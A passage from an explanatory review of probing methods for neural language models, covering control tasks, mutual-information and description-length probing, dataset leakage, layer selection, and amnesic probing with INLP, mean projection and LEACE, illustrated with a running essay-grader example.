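Control tasks can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first recurrent layer than on its second, but its control-task selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). One explanation is that the first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can more easily recognise the word and use that to guess its part of speech. The untrained network had a selectivity of only 20.6, although its accuracy was nearly the same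 as the second layer's. This suggests that ELMo's second layer learned something useful.

Researchers still use the method; *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, applies it to part-of-speech probes. But random labels may not cleanly isolate the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared. Other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes only from the probe, because the hidden states help the probe recognise the words even though they don't contain the random tags.

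The method suits words better than sentences because words recur. A probe that memorises the label for "cat" during training can reuse it when "cat" appears in the test set. An essay normally appears only once. If a researcher gave 2,000 essays random labels, memorising the labels of 1,500 would not help a probe with the other 500. Even a powerful probe would score at chance, so subtracting its score would only repeat the comparison with guessing. Researchers can instead measure how well a probe fits shuffled labels on its own training examples, as Pimentel and colleagues do in *Pareto Probing*. For sentences, Belinkov suggests using the control datasets of Ravichander and colleagues, in which the property cannot help the original model with its task.

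Shuffled labels can still reveal a faulty experiment. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers changed a model's hidden states and used a probe to locate the change. The probe was 83.1% accurate with the real labels and 12.0% accurate with shuffled ones. A high score on the shuffled labels would have suggested that information about the answers had leaked into the test.

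### Should the probe be as strong as possible?

Control tasks favour probes that are bad at memorising. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue instead for using the most accurate probe available, however complex. Their argument starts from a definition of what a probe measures.

Let T be the property and R the hidden state. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, so a yes/no property with even odds has an entropy of 1. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the hidden state and makes the best possible use of it. The mutual information is the difference:

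I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can calculate H(T | R), the uncertainty about a property T that remains once the hidden states R are known, but a probe's expected loss in bits per example gives an upper limit on it. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's hidden states share at least about 3.38 bits with the property. A worse probe, with a loss of 1 bit, would have given an estimate of only 2.61 bits. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, limiting the probe only makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no real difference between a probe that learns the task and a probe that finds the information in the hidden states.

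They also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. They consider control tasks odd tests because a lookup table with no trained weights would solve one about as well as possible, and because the fixed random tags remove the ambiguity that real words have ("love" can be a noun or a verb).

This definition has an awkward consequence, which follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let S be the input text. The hidden state is the result of a fixed computation on S, and the theorem says that no such computation can add information about T:

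I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

The essay grader's hidden states can't contain more information than the essay itself about whether the student cites the reading, because anyone who has the essay can run the grader to get those hidden states.

Pimentel and colleagues go further and show that the two amounts are equal under a mild assumption, that different texts always lead to different hidden states. One could then recover the text from the hidden states, at least in principle. Applying the same theorem to this reverse step gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), so

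I(T; R) = I(T; S)

If "encodes" means "has mutual information with", the grader encodes everything that can be worked out from an essay's text, including whether it cites the reading and how many times it contains the letter *e*. An untrained grader would encode the same things if it also gave different essays different hidden states, and so would an encrypted copy of the essay. So when a study reports that a model "encodes" a property in this sense, we learn only that the property can be worked out from the text.

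Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and suggest that researchers study ease of extraction instead, which is closer to what most people mean by "encodes". An encrypted essay contains all the information in the original, but no ordinary probe could extract it. However, ease has no obvious unit, and it can depend on the kind of probe, the number of training examples and the amount of computation.

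### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline for their estimates. A control task changes the labels, whereas their control function, c, changes the hidden states. In their experiments, it replaced each hidden state with a static vector for the same word, which removes the context. The gain is the information lost in the process:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

The loss for English parts of speech was 0.23 bits with BERT's hidden states and 0.39 bits with fastText, a set of static word embeddings. The estimated gain from context was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty of 3.61 bits. Pimentel and colleagues repeated this in eleven languages, and BERT beat fastText in only five. BERT was ahead in all eleven at labelling the grammatical relation between two words, a task that depends more on context, but by at most 12% of the original uncertainty.

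In some languages the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative, for example −0.13 bits in Turkish. The true gain cannot be negative, because removing context cannot add information. The estimates were wrong because the probes had limited training data and BERT's hidden states were harder to learn from than fastText's vectors. The estimates therefore depended partly on ease of extraction, which the theory leaves out.

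Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same mathematics to defend Hewitt and Liang. They split the probe's loss into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero for a perfect probe. H(T) is the same for every model. A low loss can therefore come from informative hidden states, which make I(T; R) large, or from a probe that has fitted the task well, which makes KL small. Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate these two explanations, so their distinction also makes sense in information theory.

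Zhu and Rudzicz compared control tasks, which change the labels, with control functions, which change the hidden states. If one measures both by loss instead of accuracy, each estimates the information in the hidden states with an error that depends on the difference between the probe's KL divergence on the real task and its KL divergence on the control. With ideal randomisation, the two errors differ only by terms that do not depend on the model, so the two controls are nearly equivalent.

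The experiments support this less clearly. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked probes from more than 10,000 training configurations by each criterion and report that the rankings "highly agree". But the rank correlations between Hewitt and Liang's criterion and Pimentel and colleagues' were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Correlations between accuracy and loss for the same control were about as low, from 0.06 to 0.18, so much of the disagreement may come from comparing accuracy with loss. The proof also assumes that the random labels are independent of the hidden states. In Hewitt and Liang's version, each word keeps its random tag and the hidden state helps to identify the word, which is how a probe could reach 92.8%. Although the two controls are closely related in theory, researchers may choose different probes depending on which one they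 use.

### Minimum description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction by how much the hidden states help compress the labels. In this setup, a sender has the hidden states and the labels, a receiver has only the hidden states, and the sender tries to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states have a simple relation to the labels, a probe can learn it from a few examples and predict the remaining labels, so the sender needs few bits.

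In the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any help from a probe and costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave a probability of p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap and confident mistakes are expensive. After each block, both sides train a new probe on all the labels sent so far. The total is

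L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the numbers of labels sent by the end of each block, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. The sender never transmits the probe's weights, because the receiver can train an identical probe.

Suppose there are eight essays and two yes/no properties: whether the essay cites the reading and whether it is ironic. The blocks end after the second, fourth and eighth essays. For simplicity, the probe gives the correct label the same probability for every essay in a block.

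| Labels sent | Training essays | Cites the reading | Is ironic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 bits | 2 × 1 = 2 bits |
| 3–4 | 2 | p = 0.8: 2 × 0.32 = 0.64 bits | p = 0.5: 2 × 1 = 2 bits |
| 5–8 | 4 | p = 0.9: 4 × 0.15 = 0.61 bits | p = 0.9: 4 × 0.15 = 0.61 bits |
| Total | | 3.25 bits | 4.61 bits |

Without a probe, each set of labels would take 8 bits to encode. By the last block, the probe predicts both properties equally well, so comparing final scores would show no difference. The code for irony is longer because the probe needed more examples to learn it.

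Voita and Titov measured both accuracy and code length for probes of ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's control task for comparison. On the first recurrent layer, a large nonlinear probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones. The code lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the static word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer (302 kilobits against 173). The probe could memorise the random tags, but only with a lot of training data.

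Code length also separated trained from untrained networks. In another dataset, a probe for parts of speech had an accuracy of 97.8% and a code length of 192 kilobits on ELMo's first recurrent layer. On a version with random weights above the word vectors, the accuracy was 95.7% and the code length was 294 kilobits. Code length gave more stable results, too. Accuracy was higher on ELMo's first recurrent layer than on the second with one random seed and lower with another, while the order of the code lengths did not change.

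A second method, the variational code, includes the probe's weights directly in the code length and removes neurons that add more to that length than they save. It gave similar results. The hidden layers of the final probes had between 33 and 75 neurons for real tags, compared with 137 to 481 for random tags. Learning from little data and needing only a small probe therefore both seem to be signs of a simple relation between the hidden states and the labels.

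Minimum description length doesn't replace control tasks, because the two can rank layers differently. ELMo's first recurrent layer had the shorter code for real tags, 96 kilobits against 115 for the second, but the second had the higher control-task selectivity. Code length measures how easily a probe can predict the property, even if it does so by recognising the word, whereas selectivity discounts success that comes from recognising the word. Code length is therefore the better guide to which layer makes tagging easiest, while selectivity is more useful for finding where the model goes beyond word identity.

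Interpreting a code length also requires knowing the probe, the training procedure and the dataset. The length grows with the number of examples, and for the variational code it depends on assumptions about which probe weights are likely. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues point out that researchers can choose those assumptions to favour a particular kind of probe.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, later revised the mutual-information view to account for limited data. Their measure is the loss of a predictor without hidden states minus the loss of one with hidden states, after both have learned from the same N examples. The data-processing inequality no longer holds for this quantity, so a language model can increase the information a probe can extract by turning text into a form that is easier to learn from. The value can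 also be negative. With very little data, probes overfit BERT's large hidden states and did worse than a predictor that ignored them. The revision moved a position that began as a case for the strongest probe much closer to Voita and Titov's, and both now make the amount of training data part of the result. A careful report would therefore state how well a linear probe trained on 1,500 essays can predict evidence, rather than say only that "the grader encodes evidence."

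### Accuracy and complexity together

*Pareto Probing* reports a probe's accuracy and complexity side by side, because either criterion alone leads to silly results. Pursuing only accuracy means building the best possible tagger, which is ordinary language engineering and reveals little about the model. If simplicity is the only criterion, the best representation of a word will seem to be a bare code for its identity, since a very simple probe can't use much else.

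Pimentel and colleagues therefore trained many probes for each model, from very simple to complex, and kept those for which no other probe was both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a curve, the model's Pareto frontier. If one model's frontier is higher than another's, probes of the same complexity extract the property more accurately from the first model. When complexity was measured by the size of a linear probe's weights, both fastText and the bare word codes beat BERT at every level of complexity on part-of-speech tags in Basque, Finnish and Turkish.

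BERT probably doesn't encode less grammar than a list of word vectors, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute the earlier result to the task. When they trained probes to predict the full dependency structure of a sentence, the order changed. Measured by the area under each frontier, BERT scored 0.57 in English, fastText 0.40 and random word vectors 0.39. BERT was ahead in four of the five languages and slightly behind fastText in Marathi, which has a very small dataset. If a property is easy to predict, even the best probe may show little difference between a good model and a word list. For the same reason, probing an essay grader for whether an essay contains quotation marks would be a poor test of the grader.

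### Faults in the data

*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) argues that the datasets caused many of the problems earlier researchers had blamed on the probes. In edge probing, a probe receives the hidden states for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label, such as whether "Barack Obama" is a person or a place. The paper exam​ines 17 such datasets and counts the test items that also appear in the training data with only one label. If "Google" is always labelled an organisation in the training data, a probe can label it correctly in the test by memorising the word.

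Between 90% and 98% of test items in the three part-of-speech datasets were of this kind, compared with only 3% in a dataset about relations between nouns. Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed these items from the tests and compared BERT with a copy that had random weights. On part-of-speech tags from the Penn Treebank, the collection that Hewitt and Liang used, a nonlinear probe scored 84% on the real BERT and 49% on the random one. The drops they report imply scores of about 97% and 83% before filtering. Much of the random network's success had come from repeated words, so removing these items widened the gap from roughly 14 points to 35.

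The trained model didn't always score higher after filtering. On a set of difficult pronouns, a linear probe scored 48% on BERT and 50% on the random version. But in most datasets the difference between the two was clear without control tasks or code lengths, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that minimum description length is needed for large datasets. They reason that the description length of a simple probe depends mainly on its size and the number of examples, which are the same for a trained and an untrained network. Any difference must then come from how well the probe fits, which an ordinary probe already measures. This argument is reasonable for linear probes with plenty of data, but weaker for the large nonlinear probes that Voita and Titov used. Filtering also requires someone to know which shortcut to remove.

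Information about test items can also leak into training when related items are split between the two sets. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) studied probes for wrong answers to questions about scientists. When a random split put questions about the same person in both training and test data, a nonlinear probe modelled on Aiersilan's had an AUROC of 0.867 for Mistral and 0.863 for Qwen. When all the questions about a person had to stay on one side, the figures fell to 0.681 and 0.713. The probe had apparently learned which people the model got wrong. Another method in the same study lost much less, so the size of the problem depends on the probe. The study did not use Aiersilan's own benchmarks, but its results are a reason to check how the data were split for any hallucination probe with a near-perfect score. With essays, the safe choice would be to keep all of a student's work on one side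 of the split and to test on essay questions that were not used in training.

Leakage can push a score below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset of paired, nearly identical examples with opposite labels. After a random split, a test example often had its partner in the training data, and the probe gave it the partner's label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24%. When each pair was kept together, accuracy at that layer was 56%, and the best layer reached about 88%. A researcher who used the random split to choose a layer could easily have chosen a bad one.

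### Picking the best layer

Even with clean data, picking the best of 24 layers by its test score can add several points to the reported accuracy by chance. Suppose the probe on each layer of the essay grader has a true accuracy of 90%. On 500 test essays, a probe's measured accuracy would typically differ from that by about 1.3 points. If the probes' errors were independent across layers, the best layer would score about 92.6% on average. With only 100 essays and a property that no layer contains, the best layer would score about 60% on average, even though the true accuracy on every layer is 50%.

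In practice, neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is usually smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model and compared the highest score with the score of a layer chosen on separate data. The average difference for each task was between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) chose the best direction in each layer on one half of its held-out data and reported results on the other half. The results barely changed, and the layer used in the study stayed within 0.006 AUROC of the best one.

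A bigger risk is reading too much into which layer scores highest. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) probed two models for reasoning mistakes and got its highest AUROC, 0.726, at layer 23 of the smaller one. The uncertainty interval, 0.708 to 0.745, overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. This result is good enough for choosing where to put a probe, but it doesn't show that the model detects its mistakes at layer 23 in particular.

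*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose its layer by cross-validation within the training set. Like using a separate validation set, this keeps the test data out of the choice. A permutation test is also useful when there are few examples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had only 100 examples and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, so overfitting was a serious risk. For each layer, the researchers shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure 200 times to see what scores it produced with random labels. Researchers who probe essay-scoring models have also used permutation tests. However, testing each layer separately doesn't correct for choosing the best one. To correct for that, the researcher has to record the highest score across all layers in each shuffle and compare the highest real score with those.

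## Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can pass every check in the previous section and still detect something that the model never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models on a task where the probed property could not help.

### Properties the task doesn't need

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The standard training set, MultiNLI, has 392,702 pairs of sentences. Ravichander and colleagues kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense is the same throughout this control dataset, tense can't help a model choose between answers. They made two more control datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison,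 they trained the same kinds of model on equally large samples of MultiNLI in which the relevant property varied.

They then probed all the models with new sentences, split evenly between the two labels, so guessing would score 50%. The words that carried the property in the probe's test sentences did not appear in its training sentences, so the probe could not memorise them. For a recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) that averages its hidden states over the sentence, the probes scored as follows:

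| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property could have helped the model. Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which earlier researchers had trained on other text. When the models started with random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense could have helped the model. The automatic tense labels agreed with an existing set of labels only 89% of the time, so the control datasets probably contained some present-tense sentences that should have been excluded.

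Ravichander and colleagues avoided that problem by using an artificial task. They trained a network to decide whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter, and inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states kept less information about the *c*. A large model may therefore encode a property simply because it has spare capacity.

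### When probed information does affect behaviour

Other studies have found that the information a probe detects does affect the model's output. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how a recurrent language model chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the model's internal states. In the upper layer, a probe was right about 90% of the time when the model chose the correct verb, but only 62% of the time when it chose the wrong one.

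Giulianelli and colleagues then used the probes to change the model's states. After the model had read the subject, they paused it, calculated how to reduce the probes' error, and moved the states slightly in that direction. In the example sentence, the model had narrowly preferred "suggest", but after the change it clearly preferred "suggests". Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. There were only 41 ordinary sentences, so the first increase is just three more correct answers, while the second is 18 more out of 369. The researchers had to supply the correct grammatical number themselves, so this tests whether the model uses the information but isn't a practical way to improve the model.

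A probe may also help predict which features a model will use after further training. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained models to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In each dataset, one feature, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject, always determined the answer. A second feature, such as starting with a word like "often", was irrelevant to grammar but usually accompanied the first. The researchers then added counterexamples, ungrammatical sentences with the irrelevant feature, until the model classified nearly everything correctly.

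Across 20 pairs of features, models needed fewer counterexamples when the relevant feature was easier to extract than the irrelevant one. The researchers measured ease of extraction by minimum description length, and its rank correlation with the number of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. They trained the whole model during this measurement instead of freezing it, so this was not quite a probe in the usual sense. They also note that they have not shown ease of extraction to be the cause.

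If the same pattern holds for essays, a model might learn to grade by length rather than evidence when length is easier to extract and most long essays in the training data cite the reading. A researcher could check for this before training the grader.

### Iterative nullspace projection

For amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a trained model's hidden states with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had developed this method in *Null It Out* (2020) to remove information such as gender from word vectors.

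1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every hidden state.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

For a yes/no property and a probe with weights **w**, the second step multiplies each hidden state by the matrix

P = I − **ww**ᵀ / ‖**w**‖²

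where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The matrix P subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along **w** and keeps everything at right angles to it. The vectors that remain all satisfy **w**·**h** = 0, and the set of such vectors is the probe's nullspace.

The probe trained earlier on two-number hidden states had weights of (1.5, −0.5). Its matrix has rows (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), which gives:

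| Essay | Before | After | Probe's score before | Probe's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0 |
| B | (−1, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | −2.5 | 0 |
| C | (1, 4) | (1.3, 3.9) | −0.5 | 0 |

Essays A and B, which the probe had separated with 92% confidence, are now at the same point. All three essays lie on one line, and the probe gives each a 50% chance of citing the reading. But essay C is further along the line than the others. If essays that cite the reading tend to lie further along it, a second probe can still detect them, which is why the method repeats. In this example, a second round would reduce every essay to (0, 0). Real hidden states have hundreds of dimensions and can lose many of them before nothing is left.

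A probe for a property with more than two labels has a row of weights for each label, so each round can remove up to one direction per label. Each new probe's directions are at right angles to those already removed, so the separate projections combine into a single one that the researcher can apply to new text.

INLP removes only what a linear probe can find. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors in 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy dropped from 100% to 49.3%, but a nonlinear classifier still reached 85.0%. INLP can also remove more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds and changed the rest of the space less.

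### Six properties in BERT

Removing many directions from a hidden state damages it whatever those directions contain, so a model may get worse even if it did not use the property that was removed. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. If that lowers performance as much, the original drop is not evidence that the model uses the property.

Their other control tests whether the procedure has removed more than the property. They attached a short vector to each altered hidden state to represent the correct label, such as "noun", and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the drop in accuracy. This tests intervention selectivity, which is how little an intervention disturbs properties other than its target. It is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's control-task selectivity.

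The first experiment tested six properties of words on the last layer of a BERT model whose hidden states have 768 numbers. Dependency labels give a word's role in the sentence, such as subject or object. Part of speech came in a fine version with 45 tags and a coarse one with 12. Entity labels mark names of people, places and so on. The last two properties were whether a word starts or ends a phrase. In this experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT was right about 94% of the time before any removal. The last three columns show how often it predicted the right word after removal.

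| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Property removed | Random directions removed | Label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Entity label | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
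| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Removing dependency labels caused the largest drop in accuracy, from 94.12% to 7.05%, but this result is one of the hardest to interpret. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. The difference of about five percentage points only weakly supports Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that dependency information is important for predicting words. Giving the labels back restored accuracy to only 73.78%, so the procedure had also removed other useful information.

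The evidence that BERT uses part of speech is much better. Removing the fine tags lowered its accuracy by 44 points more than removing random directions did, and removing the coarse tags lowered it by 28 points more. In both cases, giving the labels back brought accuracy close to the original 94% or above it. Accuracy can exceed the original because the output layer now receives the correct label as extra information. The control doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of retraining the output layer, so some of the recovery may come from retraining.

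A linear probe could detect the start and end of a phrase 83% to 85% of the time, far more often than guessing would. But when either property was removed, the model's accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The last layer therefore contains information that a probe can decode but that the last step of the model doesn't need.

Elazar and colleagues also ranked the six properties by probe accuracy and by the effect of removing them. The correlation between the two rankings was close to zero (0.085, p = 0.871), and they concluded that probing performance "is not correlated to task importance". Six properties are too few to support that conclusion, because a rank correlation across six items has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

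The near-zero correlation also depends on how probe accuracy and the damage from removal are measured. Entity labels have the highest probe accuracy, for example, but always guessing the most common label would score 86%. Ranking the probes by their margin over such guessing raises the correlation with the loss in accuracy to 0.77. Keeping the original ranking but subtracting the damage from random removal raises it to 0.58. Neither correlation is statistically significant, so the table does not establish whether more decodable properties tend to be more important.

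### Hidden words and earlier layers

BERT learned by predicting hidden words, so predicting a visible word is an odd test. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with each target word hidden, which lowered BERT's accuracy before any removal to about 57%. Removing the coarse part-of-speech tags reduced it to 33%, while random removal reduced it to 55%. Removing phrase boundaries now had a small effect, lowering accuracy by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends. For dependency labels, the procedure counted 820 removed directions, more than the hidden state has. Accuracy was 4.67% with either kind of removal, so we can't tell from this comparison whether BERT uses dependency labels.

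The averages combine large drops in accuracy for some kinds of word with much smaller drops for others. Without the coarse tags, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions such as "and" and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT often replaced short grammatical words with nouns and verbs, predicting "rotate" instead of "and" in one sentence. Part of speech seems to matter most when it narrows the choice to a few words, which it doesn't do for nouns because there are thousands of them.

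Elazar and colleagues then removed properties from earlier layers and let the remaining layers run. When the target word was hidden, removing the coarse part of speech hurt performance most around layer 3 and at layer 12, the last one, but a probe could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. When the word was visible, a probe could read it with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removal hurt most at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points. A researcher could not have used the probe's accuracy to find the most important layers in either case.

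Later layers can also restore what the researcher removes. With the word visible, removing the coarse tags from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for a layer in the second half. The information removed from early layers may return because INLP leaves nonlinear traces, or because attention brings it back from neighbouring words. As with the edits to Othello-GPT's board, changing one layer may have little effect even if the model needs the information.

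### When removing a property changes nothing

Removing phrase boundaries at the last layer had no effect, but Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process them earlier. The hidden-word results give this some support, because removing phrase starts did the most harm at layers 5 and 7, and removing phrase ends did the most harm at layer 6. A null result at one layer therefore applies only to the steps after it.

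Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, give a clearer example. They chose a task that a model can't do without information about grammatical number. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT has to prefer "goes" to "go" because "boy" is singular. They used INLP to remove this information either from the subject noun or from the position of the hidden verb. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when they did this at each of five layers.

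| Layer | Number removed from the noun | Number removed at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing random directions at these layers lowered performance by at most one point. A linear probe could decode the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer. By layer 10, this information has already reached the verb's position, so removing it from the noun has no effect. A researcher who tested only the noun at that layer might wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use the noun's number to choose a verb.

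Even at the right layer, a probe can find a direction that the model barely uses. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs, and that removing the verbs' directions from a noun did not make BERT worse at choosing the verb's form. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could read the number of both almost perfectly, but removing its directions at the hidden verb had little effect on BERT's choice.

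They also blocked attention to see how the information travels. Performance fell by about 10 points when they stopped the verb's position from attending to the noun, and by up to 40 when they stopped every word from doing so. Much of the information must therefore reach the verb through other words. Researchers can look for these routes with causal tracing, which restores one hidden state at a time.

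Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied the same kind of agreement with sparse autoencoders, mainly in Pythia-70m, a small left-to-right model. Removing "plural" features from a plural subject made the model choose singular verbs. Removing "singular" features had less effect, perhaps because singular is the model's default, so there is little to remove. Results were similar in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

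Pythia-70m also had features that marked plural nouns but did not affect the verb, which fits Ravichander and colleagues' finding that models encode information their task doesn't require. One feature affected the verb only when other words separated it from the subject, so a test on short sentences such as "The children play" would have missed the feature's effect.

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to doubt null results. It studies natural language inference using sentence pairs in which the right answer depends on exactly two properties: how the words swapped between the sentences are related, and whether the context reverses the direction of the inference. For example, "She bought apples" implies "She bought fruit" because apples are a kind of fruit, but "She didn't buy apples" does not imply "She didn't buy fruit"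 because the negation reverses the direction.

In one model with an accuracy of about 80%, INLP reduced a probe's accuracy on the word relation from 81% to 40%, but the model's own accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points. Removing the context property, alone or together with the word relation, also made no difference. Rozanova and colleagues then removed the correct answer itself, and the model's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. In another model, it fell by 16.5 points.

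A model can't answer correctly without information about the answer, so the removal must have been incomplete. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the hidden states contain many copies of the information, while INLP removes few directions when a property has only two or three labels. But later rounds should have removed any copies that a linear probe could read. If the model's final classifier were linear, it would be a linear probe that still worked after the removal. It seems more likely that the classifier used information in a nonlinear form, or that INLP's probes missed some directions.

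They propose the opposite method, mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that the probes found and discards the rest. The model's accuracy rose quickly as they added back the directions for the word relation or for the answer, but with the directions for the context property it rose little faster than with random ones. This test can show that a few directions contain enough information for the model to do well, though the model may not need those particular directions.

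The random control was also unreliable when few directions remained. Keeping as few as three random directions sometimes restored the model's full accuracy and sometimes left it far lower. A single random draw can therefore make a property look irrelevant by chance, so researchers should repeat the control with many draws and report how much the results vary.

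## Can one property be removed or changed without disturbing others?

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the amnesic probing experiments on BERT for only three of the six properties because they could not get the data for the others. They used INLP, the original removal method, and two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, which remove far fewer directions.

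In the table, the first number in each pair is BERT's accuracy after removing the property, and the second is its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead. Its accuracy before any removal was 94.12%. The second column lists the number of directions removed for each of the three properties, in order.

| Removal method | Directions removed | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
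|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 738, 585, 264 | 7.05 / 12.31 | 12.31 / 56.47 | 61.92 / 89.65 |
| INLP, replication | 779, 765, 240 | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 41, 45, 12 | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 41, 45, 12 | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

In the replication, removing random directions hurt BERT more than INLP did for both dependency labels and fine part-of-speech tags, so those INLP results no longer show that BERT uses either property. The change matters most for the fine tags, which had the largest gap in the original study, 44 points. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to randomness in INLP, such as the probes' starting weights. INLP needed more rounds this time and removed 765 directions instead of 585.

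The new INLP results aren't evidence that BERT ignores syntax either, because INLP and the random control both removed so much of its hidden states that comparing them shows almost nothing about what BERT uses. The hidden states have only 768 dimensions, so removing 765 random directions leaves about three, and removing 779 leaves none. INLP's directions overlapped more and removed only 617 independent dimensions for the fine tags and 629 for dependency labels, so the random control probably destroyed more than INLP did.

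### Removing a property in one step

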